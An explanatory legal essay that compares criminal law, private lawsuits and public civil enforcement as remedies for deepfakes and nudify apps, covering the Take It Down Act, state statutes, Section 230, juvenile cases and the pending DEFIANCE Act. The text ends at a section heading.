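# Private lawsuits or criminal law: how to remedy deepfakes and other generative AI harms

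## The harms and the three ways the law can respond

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or video on request. Some people use it to make false material about real individuals, including deepfakes, which are realistic images, videos or recordings in which someone appears to do or say something they never did. American legislators have made certain deepfakes a crime, given victims a right to sue, and authorized public bodies to bring civil cases against the people or companies responsible. Lawyers and victims' advocates disagree about which of these responses does the most good and how much each restricts lawful speech.

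A hypothetical school case shows how they differ. A fifteen-year-old girl posts a fully clothed photograph of herself. A classmate uploads it to a nudify service (a website or app that turns an ordinary photograph into a fake nude) and sends the result to a group chat. Within a day much of the school has seen it. Since 2023, nearly 90 schools in 28 countries have reported pupils doing this to classmates, according to *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026), a study of the internet forums where people trade such tools.

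A prosecutor could charge the classmate. Publishing such an image is a federal crime under the Take It Down Act of 2025, and most states have their own offence. But the deepfake offences in California and Colorado do not apply to makers under eighteen, according to the online state-by-state collection of statutes from C.A. Goldberg, a law firm that represents victims. A prosecutor there would need a different charge.

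The girl's lawyer could file a civil claim against the classmate, seeking money and an order to delete the image and stop sharing it. In a few states she could also sue the company behind the nudify service. A regulator would more likely focus on the companies than on the classmate. If the picture reached a social network that failed to remove it within 48 hours of a valid request, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection agency, could seek penalties. In some states the attorney general or a city attorney could sue the nudify service.

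### The three routes compared

A criminal prohibition allows the state to prosecute the wrongdoer and may lead to a fine or prison. A private right of action is the injured person's statutory right to sue the wrongdoer in civil court. In public civil enforcement, a public body such as the FTC or an attorney general brings civil proceedings for penalties or court orders.

| | Criminal prohibition | Private right of action | Public civil enforcement |
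|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides to act | Police and prosecutors; a victim can report but cannot compel a charge | The victim | The public body |
| Who pays | The public | The victim, or a lawyer working for a share of the award; under some statutes the losing defendant repays the fees | The public |
| Standard of proof | Beyond reasonable doubt | Balance of probabilities | Usually balance of probabilities |
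| Investigative powers | Search warrants, seizure of devices, subpoenas, arrest | Subpoenas and exchange of evidence under court rules, mostly after filing | Compulsory demands for documents and testimony, often before filing; no arrests |
| Outcome | Conviction, fine, probation or prison | Damages; an order to delete or stop | Civil penalties; an order to change or stop |
| Who receives any money | The state keeps fines; a court may order restitution to the victim | The victim | Usually the treasury; some statutes allow payments to victims |

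The same evidence can lead to different results under the civil and criminal standards of proof. The civil standard, "balance of probabilities" (in the United States, "preponderance of the evidence"), means more likely than not. Suppose the upload came from a laptop that the classmate shared with a brother who hardly ever used it. A civil court could find against the classmate on that evidence alone, while a criminal jury might well acquit.

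A legislature can use all three routes for the same image, as Arkansas does. Under the Arkansas statutes that C.A. Goldberg reproduces, knowingly creating or distributing a sexual deepfake of an identifiable person without consent is a misdemeanour the first time and a felony after that. The victim may sue whoever caused the image to exist and the company that provided the image generator, and a plaintiff who wins recovers attorney's fees. The attorney general may also sue the company if it had no reasonable safeguards against such images.

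California legislators built a similar mixture in stages. In 2019 they gave the depicted person a right to sue, with statutory damages of up to $150,000. The law sets these damages in advance, so a plaintiff need not prove the size of the loss. A deepfake offence took effect in January 2025. *Deepfakes, Real Enforcement Challenges* (Louk, 2026) recounts how the legislature later that year extended the civil statute to nudification websites and let the attorney general and city and county attorneys enforce it. Louk, a deputy city attorney in San Francisco, favours putting public enforcement ahead of individual suits.

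Statutes also differ in which act they punish. The federal offence covers distributing a sexual fake of an adult but not making or possessing one, as Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026) explain in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, a comparison of American and English law by researchers mostly at the UK's AI Security Institute. A man who makes fake nudes of a colleague and keeps them on his phone therefore commits no crime under the Take It Down Act, but he does in Arkansas, and in England and Wales, where Parliament made creation an offence in 2025.

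All three routes normally apply after the harm is done. The alternative is to impose duties on AI developers and platforms in advance. In Mercatus Center's *The Deepfake Challenge*, the policy analyst Dean W. Ball argues that states should avoid such duties, because nobody yet knows whether companies can meet them, and should instead hold liable the people who spread harmful fakes. Nearly every state deepfake law took that approach when he wrote. The distinction has since become less clear. Liability for missing safeguards, as in Arkansas, gives companies a reason to act before harm occurs. So does the federal requirement that platforms remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request.

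### The harms, and why intimate deepfakes dominate the law

The fake nude is the main example of what the law calls an intimate deepfake, a realistic sexual or nude image or video of a real person made with software and without that person's consent. Four other harms raise the same choice of remedy. Companies and individuals copy a performer's voice or likeness without permission. Fraudsters imitate a relative or an employer to obtain money. Campaigns and their supporters circulate fabricated footage of candidates. Chatbots sometimes produce output that injures the user or a third person, such as false accusations or encouragement to self-harm. In chatbot cases, there may be no human maker to prosecute or sue, which leaves the provider as the only possible defendant.

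Most recent state deepfake laws address intimate deepfakes. Of the 64 deepfake laws that states enacted in 2025 up to 10 July, 42 concerned sexually explicit material and 8 concerned political communications, according to the *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025) from Ballotpedia, a non-profit encyclopedia of American politics. Legislators have also paid attention to political deepfakes. In *The Current Landscape of Deepfake Legislation in the United States*, Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo (2025) analysed 319 state bills from 2019 to 2024 and found that most concerned either political or sexual content.

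The sexual bills have fared so well partly because almost nobody defends the conduct. Louk describes near-universal agreement across both parties that it must stop. Most states also already prohibited sharing real intimate photographs without consent, so legislators could extend the law to fakes by amending a definition, as MultiState's legislative tracker, *State Laws on Nonconsensual Explicit Deepfakes*, observes. And banning fake nudes of private people restricts little political speech, whereas banning deepfakes of candidates restricts speech in the middle of an election. Fraud needed new law least, since deceiving people out of their money was a crime long before voice cloning existed. For copied voices and likenesses, many states already recognised a "right of publicity", which protects against unauthorised commercial use of a person's identity.

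The scale of intimate deepfakes is harder to state than the number of laws. The available figures measure quite different things:

- Websites that let users nudify images of real people receive more than 40 million unique visitors a month, a figure that Mai and colleagues take from an earlier report. It measures traffic, and a visitor may make no image or a hundred. Louk gives an estimate of 24 million monthly users for September 2023, which suggests strong growth, although the two counts may not cover the same sites.
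- The school incidents that Medeiros and colleagues mention involve at least 600 identified victims, more than 60 of them in a single North American case. These are cases that came to light, so the true number is higher, perhaps much higher.
- In 2025 the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which runs the American hotline for child sexual abuse material, received over 30,000 reports of users trying to generate such material with AI. These are attempts that somebody noticed, and better detection raises the number as surely as more abuse does.
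- The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such material, reported a rise of 26,385% in AI-generated child abuse videos between 2024 and 2025. That is roughly a 265-fold increase. A multiple of that size nearly always means a very small starting number, so it is better evidence of how quickly video tools arrived than of how many videos exist.
- On the supply side, Medeiros and colleagues found links to 54 commercial nudification apps in six Reddit communities over 165 days in 2025.

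None of these is a rate of victimisation. The closest is from a 2024 survey by the child-protection group Thorn, cited by Louk. One in eight people aged 13 to 20 said they personally knew a victim. That figure overstates the share of young people who are victims, because a whole class may know the same girl.

### Two limits on every route

Two bodies of federal law restrict what any legislature can do here. The first is Section 230, a 1996 provision that bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information supplied by "another information content provider". Courts have read it broadly since *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), where a federal appeals court held that a service keeps its immunity even when it knows that a post is unlawful. So if the classmate's picture is on a social network, the law can reach the classmate far more easily than the network.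 The immunity does not extend to federal criminal law. According to Louk, most commentators think it does not stop the FTC from enforcing the 48-hour removal duty either, because Congress placed the Take It Down Act in a part of the Communications Act that Section 230 exempts. A victim who sues a network for ignoring her request has a weaker case, since the Act gives her no right of action and the network can still plead immunity. Section 230 also overrides conflicting state laws. In August 2025 a federal judge, John Mendez, barred California from enforcing against X and Rumble a statute that required large platforms to block deceptive election content, according to Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019* onwards. Because the immunity covers only information from "another" provider, a service that generates the fake image itself can less easily claim it.

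The other limit is the First Amendment. When legislators restrict speech because of its content, courts normally apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. Obscenity and sexual images of real children fall outside this protection. Under *Miller v. California* (1973), material is obscene if it appeals to prurient interest by community standards, is patently offensive and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court protected wholly synthetic images of minors unless they are obscene or, as Mai and colleagues summarise the ruling, depict an actual, identifiable child. The girl in the school case is identifiable, so the ruling would not help her classmate. The law on sexual deepfakes of adults is less settled.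 According to *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026), courts have largely upheld laws against sharing real intimate images, even under strict scrutiny, because the harm to the individual is concrete. That reasoning applies less clearly to a fake, because it exposes no private material taken from the person and its maker may not be asserting that the scene took place. Laws against election fakes have done worse in court. Judge Mendez struck down California's ban on deceptive election material under the First Amendment in the same month as the platform ruling, and the state appealed.

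### What the states have enacted

In every state, sharing a real intimate image without consent can now be charged as a crime. South Carolina was the last state to create such a crime, in May 2025, according to C.A. Goldberg. Ryan (2026) reports in *49 states have passed at least one deepfake law since 2019*, a Ballotpedia bulletin, that as of 30 July 2026, 49 states had passed a deepfake law of some kind, 48 had passed one on sexual deepfakes and 33 had passed one on political deepfakes. States passed 87% of these laws in 2024 or later, so courts have had little time to interpret them. The federal Act leaves the state laws in force, according to *Explicit Images*, a list of statutes from the law school of Washington University in St. Louis.

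The figure of 48 slightly overstates coverage because it includes states whose laws protect only children. Ryan counts 36 states that have legislated on both child abuse material and intimate images of adults. For example, the only enacted Mississippi measure in the *Tracker*, a list of state bills that the consumer-advocacy group Public Citizen last updated in October 2025, covered only minors.

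The number of states that let the victim sue is much less certain. The one recent count that separates the two remedies is in McRho's *Automating Harm* (2026), a student policy paper at California State University, Sacramento. McRho read the intimate-image statutes of all fifty states and found a civil remedy in 18. Since every state has a crime, 18 would have both remedies and 32 only the criminal one. This is one person's reading, it covers laws on real images as well as fakes, and McRho names only 16 of the 18. Colorado is not among those named, although its legislature created both a crime and a civil remedy for intimate deepfakes in 2025. The total may well be too low, but the imbalance is plausible. Georgia, for instance, has a criminal statute that gives victims no private right of action, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center's survey *State Revenge Porn Policy*.

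Victims in states that offer only criminal remedies still have a federal claim. A 2022 law lets people sue in federal court for up to $150,000 over the disclosure of their intimate images. Congress wrote it with real photographs in mind and did not expressly mention AI-made ones, a gap that the sponsors of the DEFIANCE Act set out to close. Without a statute that clearly covers fakes, a victim whose local prosecutor declines the case has to rely on older, more general claims, such as invasion of privacy or intentional infliction of emotional distress.

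## The case for making it a crime

The widest American criminal prohibition on intimate deepfakes is the federal offence created by the *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, signed into law on 19 May 2025. Prosecutors could use the offence immediately, while platforms had a year to prepare for their duty to remove content.

### What a federal prosecutor must prove

If a man uses an app to put his former girlfriend's face onto a pornographic video and posts the result on a forum, the prosecutor must prove that he knowingly published it through an interactive computer service, a term that covers practically any website or app. The Act does not define "publish", so courts will have to decide whether it includes sending the video to one friend or to a closed group chat.

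The video must also depict an identifiable individual, meaning that it shows her face, her likeness or a distinguishing feature such as a birthmark. The former girlfriend easily qualifies. The actress whose body the man used usually does not, since few viewers would recognise her without her face. In *Pornographic Deepfakes*, an early proposal for a federal crime, Delfino (2019) wanted the law to treat both women as victims.

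The image must also look real. The Act calls an intimate deepfake a "digital forgery", and a reasonable person who views it as a whole must find it "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction" of the victim. This keeps cartoons, crude collages and most satire out of the offence. But if the man in the example stamps "made with AI" across the video, his lawyer can argue that no reasonable viewer would take it for real. The stamp does little for the woman, whose friends have still seen her face in a pornographic video. McGlynn and Toparlak (2024), in *Creating Sexually Explicit Deepfakes*, similarly object to the word "deepfake" because it suggests a line between real and fake that does not match what victims experience.

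The prosecutor must also prove that the person depicted did not consent to publication. The Act defines consent as an "affirmative, conscious, and voluntary authorization" free from force, fraud or coercion, and permission to make an image does not count as permission to publish it. The Act does not explicitly require that the publisher knew consent was missing, but courts often apply "knowingly" to the facts that make conduct wrongful, so a careful prosecutor would prove it anyway. This is seldom hard when the image is fake. Rosen (2025), in *Deepfakes and Intimate Partner Violence*, observes that hardly anyone agrees to appear in a fabricated sexual image, and suggests that the law should presume there was no consent once it is clear that the publisher knew the image was a forgery.

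The offence does not cover scenes that the woman voluntarily exposed in a public or commercial setting, or scenes that are a matter of public concern. The Act also exempts good-faith disclosures such as reports to the police, court filings, medical use and attempts to help the person depicted.

The last element is harm, which may be psychological, financial or reputational. Either the man must have intended it or the publication must have caused it. Rosen thinks the second alternative is important because intent is so hard to prove. Someone who posts a fake purely to earn money from clicks may seriously harm the victim without intending to.

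When the person depicted is under eighteen, the prosecutor no longer has to prove harm or a lack of consent, but must prove that the publisher intended either to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child or to arouse or gratify somebody's sexual desire. Rosen approves of dropping the harm requirement for children. The drawback is that the prosecutor must always prove intent, whereas in an adult's case proof of harm can take its place. A boy who claims that he posted a classmate's fake nude as a joke therefore has an argument, though a weak one, because the joke depended on humiliating her.

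Congress also excluded images that already count as child pornography or as obscene depictions of child abuse, which older federal statutes punish far more severely. That leaves the new offence to cover mainly fakes that show a child naked but not in sexual conduct or a lascivious pose.

Threatening to publish a deepfake is a separate crime if the purpose is to intimidate, coerce, extort or cause mental distress. The wording does not seem to require that the fake already exist, which matters because anyone can make one in minutes.

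| Offence | Adult victim | Victim under 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a real intimate image or a deepfake | 2 years | 3 years |
| Threatening to publish a real intimate image | 2 years | 3 years |
| Threatening to publish a deepfake | 18 months | 30 months |

The court can impose a fine, a prison sentence or both. It must also order the defendant to pay restitution and to forfeit the images, any profits and any personal property he used to commit the offence, such as a phone.

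### Two choices that divide the states

In Arkansas, making an image is enough for a conviction. Monash Lens' *Legal loopholes don't help victims of sexualised deepfakes abuse* (2024) lists Hawaii, Louisiana and Texas as states that had also extended their laws to creation. McGlynn and Toparlak favour this approach and cite Texas, the Australian state of Victoria and the Netherlands as models. A creation offence lets police act before anyone posts the image, and prosecutors don't have to prove who uploaded it. It also covers a man who shows the image to nobody, though police will seldom learn about him unless they search his devices for some other reason.

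Legislators must also choose whether the prosecutor has to prove that the defendant wanted to hurt the victim. *Criminalizing Revenge Porn* (Citron and Franks, 2014) examined laws against "revenge porn", the sharing of real intimate images without consent. California's law at that time was the most demanding kind, requiring proof both that the defendant intended serious emotional distress and that the victim suffered emotional harm. New York requires intent to cause harm, the federal Act accepts either intent to harm or actual harm, and the Arkansas offence requires proof of knowledge and the absence of consent.

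These differences can decide a case. In 2024 a New York court dismissed a charge against a man accused of threatening to release an intimate image of his girlfriend if she "continued to refuse" him, because the allegations did not establish that he intended harm, as the law requires. Rosen, who describes the case, argues that New York needs an offence covering threats. Under the Take It Down Act, a prosecutor could have charged the threat itself.

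### Why punish at all?

Citron and Franks, two law professors who advised legislators on these laws, made the argument that later writers have adapted to deepfakes. They argued that damages are an adequate response when conduct harms only an individual, but that criminal penalties are justified when it also harms society. They thought publishing intimate images without consent harms society, and described it as a form of sexual abuse. They pointed out that voyeurism laws already punish a person who secretly films a naked stranger without ever touching her. They also regarded the practice as sex discrimination, citing a survey in which 90% of victims were female. The survey was by the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, a campaign group on whose board they sat.

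This reasoning does not fit deepfakes perfectly. Much of the 2014 article is about betrayed confidence, as when a woman lets a partner photograph her on the understanding that he will keep the picture private. Nobody confides anything to the maker of a deepfake, and Delfino accepts that a fake does not raise the same kind of privacy concern, because it reveals nothing real. A sceptic could say that the remaining harm comes from a damaging falsehood, which is defamation, and American law leaves defamation almost entirely to private suits.

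Delfino replies that both practices violate the expectation that everything sexual should rest on consent. If deception were the only wrong, a video labelled "made with AI" would do no wrong, and few people would accept that. Yet the federal offence is narrower than this consent theory, because Congress included the "indistinguishable" requirement and so protected victims mainly where viewers might be deceived.

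If the wrong is public, the public should condemn it. Delfino argues that a criminal penalty shows that the conduct is serious and offends the whole community as well as the victim. Citron and Franks apply this reasoning to the grade of the offence, warning that making it a misdemeanour suggests the harm is minor and gives the police less reason to investigate properly. All three also expect a federal crime to prompt companies to act voluntarily, as Google and Microsoft did against child abuse images.

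The remaining premises are practical. One is that prosecution spares victims the expense of a lawsuit. Many of the victims whom Citron and Franks heard from had lost their jobs because of the images and could not pay the rent, let alone a lawyer. Few lawyers knew the field, and plaintiffs generally had to sue under their own names, which risked drawing more attention to the pictures. Citron and Franks found some successful suits, but regarded such results as out of reach for most people. In one, a judge awarded $425,000 to a woman whose former boyfriend had posted her photographs on 23 adult websites. However, a legislature can reduce some of these obstacles by letting plaintiffs use pseudonyms or recover their legal fees.

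Investigative power is harder to reproduce in a private suit. Delfino notes that makers of deepfakes can post anonymously and use software such as Tor, which hides a user's internet address, and that law enforcement has more resources than most litigants, including celebrities. But a criminal law does not guarantee that police and prosecutors will use those resources. Citron and Franks describe the case of Holly Jacobs, whose nude pictures appeared on hundreds of sites beside her work biography and email address. Police told her that her former boyfriend owned the photographs because she had given them to him. After she contacted a senator's office, Florida prosecutors charged him with misdemeanour cyberstalking, and investigators traced one post to his internet address. He said somebody had hacked him. Investigators wanted to search his computer, but the prosecutors decided they could not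 justify seeking a warrant in a misdemeanour case and dropped the charge.

The grade of an offence matters as much as its existence. Federal law classes any crime with a maximum sentence above one year as a felony, so the Take It Down Act avoids the problem that ended Jacobs's case. A state offence that begins as a misdemeanour, as Arkansas's does, may not avoid it.

The last practical premise is that many makers of deepfakes are judgment-proof, meaning that they have too little money to pay a court award, but can still be punished under criminal law. Delfino quotes the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron, who observed that having no money does not protect someone from prison. The lawyer Erica Johnstone, whom Citron and Franks quote, adds that even people with no assets fear a conviction because it "shows up on their record forever". None of these writers offers evidence that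 makers of deepfakes weigh that risk, but criminal law plainly can punish people who cannot pay damages.

Kweilin Lucas, a professor of criminal justice, makes a bolder claim, that criminal punishment could "save women's lives". Lucas is concerned with domestic abuse, because an abuser who has only ordinary photographs of a partner can now fabricate sexual ones and threaten her with them long after she leaves. Rosen, who reports the claim, also cites a survey in which 51% of victims of non-consensual pornography reported suicidal thoughts connected with the experience. The survey is a reason to take the harm seriously and to punish threats, but it doesn't show that prosecutions reduce the number of deaths, and Rosen cites no other evidence that they do.

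Delfino gave further reasons for a federal crime in addition to state ones. Someone who makes a deepfake in one state can target a woman in another, whose local police may do nothing, and it is arbitrary for protection to depend on where the victim lives. The FBI has more technical expertise than a county sheriff. Websites also cannot use Section 230 as a defence to a federal criminal charge. Harris (2019), in *Deepfakes*, reached the same conclusion after finding that tort law and the existing image-abuse statutes could not deal with fakes of private people. The statute Delfino drafted was tougher than the one Congress passed. It covered creation as well as distribution and carried up to five years in prison, or ten for a repeat offence or an image of a minor.

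### Objections

Rosen worries that every new crime adds to mass incarceration and to over-criminalisation, the spread of criminal law into conduct that milder measures could handle. Citron and Franks answer that the number of existing crimes is no reason to leave a serious harm unpunished. They are right, but their answer only addresses objections to the total number of crimes. A more careful objection concerns whom the definition of a new crime covers. Delfino criticises a 2018 Senate bill on this ground. The bill would have punished making a deepfake with intent to distribute it in a way that would assist any crime or civil wrong. The law professor Orin Kerr imagined a woman who would have committed a federal crime under the bill by handing out a comic fake of herself as president at a party loud enough to count legally as a nuisance.

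The practical weaknesses of civil suits cannot settle which deepfakes should be crimes. In Bloomberg Government's *Deepfakes Are Hard to Punish* (2025), the intellectual-property lawyer Brent Yamashita proposes making it a crime to knowingly spread any AI-made likeness of a real person without either consent or a disclaimer. Yamashita argues that civil cases take at least 18 months to reach trial and that an order against the first poster does not stop everyone else. Both points apply to one of Yamashita's examples, the fake photograph of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket, but it would be absurd to jail people for sharing that picture without a disclaimer. The argument for a crime therefore depends on how serious the wrong is, and it is much stronger for intimate deepfakes than for deepfakes in general. Even for intimate deepfakes, Rosen would prefer civil law in principle, but accepts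 criminal liability because civil suits leave enforcement to victims. Rosen sees the greatest need for it in cases with repeat offenders or vulnerable victims such as children.

The criminal standard of proof creates a different difficulty, because a claim of hacking, like the one Jacobs's former boyfriend made, may be enough to raise reasonable doubt. Police can use their search powers to look for evidence against such a claim, since a seized phone may contain the original photograph, the nudify app and the messages that accompanied the image. Few private plaintiffs get evidence that good. But search powers don't help when the police do not seize the phone, as in Jacobs's case. The victim can still sue after an acquittal, under the lower civil standard.

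When legislators require proof of intent to harm, they leave a gap in the law. Citron and Franks argue that a defendant's motive should be irrelevant, because the wrong consists in exposing someone without consent, whether for revenge, entertainment or profit. *How Iowa's "Revenge Porn" and AI-Generated Porn Laws Disproportionately Harm Women* (Arkfeld, 2026) reports that nearly 80% of perpetrators gave a motive other than hurting the victim, such as greed or voyeurism. The figure comes from a drafting guide by Franks, which a dissenting judge in Iowa cited, and it calls for caution because people who have shared such images have every reason to deny malice. But prosecutors must overcome the same denials in court, so even insincere ones make intent harder to prove. Federal law requires either intent to harm or actual harm, which closes most of the gap for adults. A gap remains when the perpetrator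 did not intend harm, the woman never learns that a fake of her is circulating, and her reputation has not yet suffered.

Prosecution also takes control away from the victim, because a prosecutor may drop a case that she wants to pursue or pursue one that she would prefer to forget. Rosen proposes offering several remedies, arguing that victims want different things and that choosing among them restores some of the autonomy the abuse took away. That works only if the other remedies exist, and the federal crime may have made one of them less secure. *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*, an article from the National Association of Attorneys General, notes that the Take It Down Act has separate offences for real images and for forgeries. Courts may infer from this that the 2022 federal right to sue covers only real images, though the article adds that the Act could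 also support the opposite reading.

### When the maker is a schoolchild

Rosen interviewed a Senate aide who was uneasy about broad criminal laws because children can easily use these tools without understanding the harm they do. Many people who make intimate deepfakes attend the same school as their victims, and states treat them very differently. California and Colorado exempt minors, while Louisiana's law on sexual images of children carries a minimum sentence of five years whatever the offender's age, according to The Markup's *Kids are making deepfakes of each other and laws aren't keeping up* (2025).

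The severity of the penalties is largely unintended. When the image shows a child, prosecutors can often use laws against child sexual abuse material, which legislators wrote with adult predators in mind. By mid-2025, 38 states had laws on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. 404 Media's *No One Knows How to Deal With Student-on-Student AI CSAM* quotes a Stanford report which found that legislators had failed to foresee how often students would target other students.

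Two 14-year-old boys at a private school in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, combined pictures of girls from yearbooks, Instagram, TikTok and video calls with images of naked adults. They made about 350 fakes depicting at least 59 girls under 18 (Scolforo, 2026, *Two private school boys get probation for using AI*). Under Pennsylvania law, making such images of minors is itself a felony, and in March 2026 each boy admitted 59 felony counts in juvenile court. The court ordered six months' probation and 60 hours of community service for each boy, no contact with the victims, and $12,000 for the victims' counselling (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, *2 Teens in Lancaster Co. Juvenile Court Ordered to Serve Probation*). If the $12,000 is the total for both boys, that is about $200 for each of the 59 girls.

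The judge said that adults who had done the same would probably be going to state prison. He also said that the boys could have the case expunged from their records after two years if they stayed out of trouble. Juvenile courts exist mainly to rehabilitate, so 59 felonies led to a punishment close to what a school might have imposed. Some of the victims would no doubt call that too lenient, and neither boy had apologised.

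Another case in the same state led to a far lighter charge. In January 2026, authorities in Radnor charged a juvenile with harassment after an investigation into alleged AI-made sexualised images, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The two cases may differ in scale, but local officials have wide discretion over how to charge a minor. The Markup warns about prosecutors having to choose between penalties meant for adults and no charge at all. Discretion also carries a risk of bias, which an expert quoted by ABC 17 News expects to fall disproportionately on young people of colour and LGBTQ+ youth.

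South Carolina and Florida sought a middle course in 2025, passing laws with what ABC 17 News calls "proportional penalties", which take into account the offender's age, intent and criminal history. Delfino, who advocates a tough federal criminal law, told the outlet that a juvenile judge should ideally consider the severity of the harm, the maker's intent and adolescent psychology.

*Addressing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Pfefferkorn, 2025), a Stanford policy brief, recommends that states put behavioural interventions ahead of punishment when one pupil targets another. This is a form of diversion, which steers an offender out of the courts and into a programme. Schools can already suspend or expel a pupil or refer him to restorative justice, in which he faces the people he has hurt and agrees how to make amends. But there is often little to divert him to. Stanford HAI's *How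 Do We Protect Children in the Age of AI?* reports that few schools appear to have any policy for these incidents, and the institute's key findings from the brief add that most do not train their staff to respond.

When offenders are young, some arguments for criminalization are stronger and others are weaker. A 14-year-old almost certainly cannot pay damages, and in Lancaster it took a police investigation to establish that there were at least 59 victims. But a juvenile record that disappears after two years is not the permanent mark Johnstone had in mind. Public condemnation is also weaker, because Pennsylvania normally closes juvenile hearings. The community heard the Lancaster victims only because the judge opened that hearing.

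The prosecution also spared the girls little distress. They told the judge how shocking it was to have to identify their own faces in pornographic pictures for detectives, and one said it was "excruciating" to go through it all again. The case also left some of their questions unanswered. On the eve of the sentencing, a lawyer for at least ten of them said he expected to sue the school and anyone else responsible, partly to find out which platforms the boys had used.

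## The case for letting victims sue

If the Lancaster girls sued the two boys as well as the school, their lawyer would probably look first at a federal right to sue that Congress created in March 2022. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Civil Action for Disclosure of Intimate Images* (2022), it was the first federal law against sharing private intimate images of adults and children without permission. The lawyer would then have to persuade a judge that the law covers fakes.

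### The 2022 right to sue

Under section 6851 of title 15 of the U.S. Code, *Civil action relating to disclosure of intimate images*, a plaintiff has to prove that the defendant disclosed an intimate image of her without her consent, and that he knew she had not consented or recklessly disregarded that fact. Recklessness means roughly that he saw a serious risk that she had not agreed and went ahead anyway. She does not have to prove that he meant to hurt her. The disclosure must also touch interstate commerce, as practically anything sent over the internet does.

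"Disclose" includes transferring an image or making it accessible, so texting it to one friend is enough. The Take It Down Act leaves open whether sharing an image with one person counts. As under that Act, a woman who posed for a photograph, or sent it to a partner herself, has not agreed to let anyone share it. The exceptions are also similar, and include commercial pornography unless someone used force or fraud to produce it.

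A plaintiff who wins can claim either her actual losses or $150,000 in liquidated damages (this statute's name for statutory damages). The court can also make the defendant pay her legal fees, order him to stop displaying or sharing the image, and protect her identity if she sues under a pseudonym. A guardian or relative can bring the claim for a child.

The doubt about fakes comes from the statute's definitions. A nude image must depict the uncovered genitals, or certain other body parts, "of an identifiable individual". In a face-swap video, the genitals belong to a performer whom viewers usually cannot identify, and in a nudify app's output they belong to nobody. A defendant would argue that neither image shows the plaintiff's body. The plaintiff would answer that both depict her body, though falsely, just as a forged photograph of a handshake depicts a handshake. A judge could accept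 either reading. A drafting error adds to the doubt, because the words that should have covered any identifiable person "engaging in sexually explicit conduct" are in a clause about bodily fluids, where they make no grammatical sense.

Supporters of reform describe the gap differently. Senator Dick Durbin, the reform's chief Senate sponsor, told colleagues that victims had "no legal remedy" (Congressional Record, *Unanimous Consent Request*, 2024). Fight for the Future (2024), a digital rights group, wrote that the law "doesn't specifically allow" suits over AI-generated images. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a civil liberties organisation, wrote that the reform would make the right to sue "more clearly cover" them, which implies that it may cover some already. The Center's description is the most accurate. Durbin overlooked state law, since Californians had been able to sue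 over sexual deepfakes for more than four years when he spoke. But the Take It Down Act has since given defendants a further argument that the existing federal right to sue does not cover deepfakes, because Congress put real images and forgeries in separate offences.

### The DEFIANCE Act

The Senate's answer is the *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*, which it passed by unanimous consent on 13 January 2026. The bill would amend section 6851 so that a person shown in an "intimate digital forgery" could sue:

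- anyone who knowingly made the fake, or possessed it, with intent to disclose it
- anyone who knowingly disclosed it
- anyone who knowingly solicited and received it, such as a man who asks a stranger on a forum to undress a colleague's photograph
- anyone who knowingly made it, even with no plan to share it, if he knew or recklessly disregarded that making it harmed her or was reasonably likely to

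In every case, the defendant must also have known, or recklessly disregarded, that the victim did not consent. The last item covers a man who keeps his fake nudes of a colleague to himself, which the Take It Down Act does not. The colleague would still have to find out that the images exist before she could sue.

The bill also closes the "made with AI" loophole in the federal offence. Like the offence, it covers only realistic fakes, but an image counts as a forgery even if a label, accompanying information or the setting suggests that it is fake. The Senate's reason, given in the bill's findings, is that labels do not reduce the harm.

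Liquidated damages would ordinarily remain at $150,000. They would rise to $250,000 if the defendant acted in connection with an actual or attempted sexual assault, stalking or harassment of the plaintiff, or if his conduct directly caused someone else to do one of these things. The second condition would cover an ex-boyfriend who posts a fake beside a woman's address, so that strangers start turning up at her door.

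A plaintiff could instead claim her actual losses plus the defendant's profits. As in copyright law, she would need to prove only his gross revenue, and he would have to prove his expenses. This option would matter most against someone who sells fakes in bulk. The court could also award punitive damages and order him to stop showing the image and destroy it.

Privacy protections would also become more specific. Judges could let the plaintiff use a pseudonym, seal or redact filings, and keep the images in the court's custody while the lawyers exchange evidence. She would have ten years to sue from the day she reasonably discovers the violation or turns eighteen, whichever comes later. A girl who learns of a fake at fifteen could therefore sue until she is nearly 28. Section 6851 currently has no time limit of its own, so the general federal limit of four years applies.

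On 2 December 2026 the bill was still at the House desk without a vote, according to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, a web page that tracks where members of Congress stand. The Washington Times (2026) reported that an earlier version also passed the Senate by unanimous consent and then stalled in the House. Semblen found no serving member on record as opposed to the bill, although it also found nothing quotable from 525 of the 533.

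The bill may have stalled for partisan reasons. Raw Story's *Terrified GOP scuttles 'splashy' bill to stop foe* (2026) recounts that four people working on the bill told Politico that Republican leaders did not want to give a victory to Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, its lead House sponsor and a possible presidential candidate. The four spoke anonymously and want the bill to pass. Jim Jordan, the Republican who chairs the House Judiciary Committee, called it "very important" but acknowledged that the committee had no plans to act on it.

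Paris Hilton, who says that more than 100,000 explicit deepfakes of her exist online, returned to the Capitol on 17 November to press for a House vote, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote*. Fight for the Future warned supporters in *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* that the sponsors would have to start over if the House broke for the year without voting. The bill will lapse if it has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Someone would then have to reintroduce it, and the Senate would have to pass it a third time, without Durbin, who did not seek re-election.

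### How two states do it

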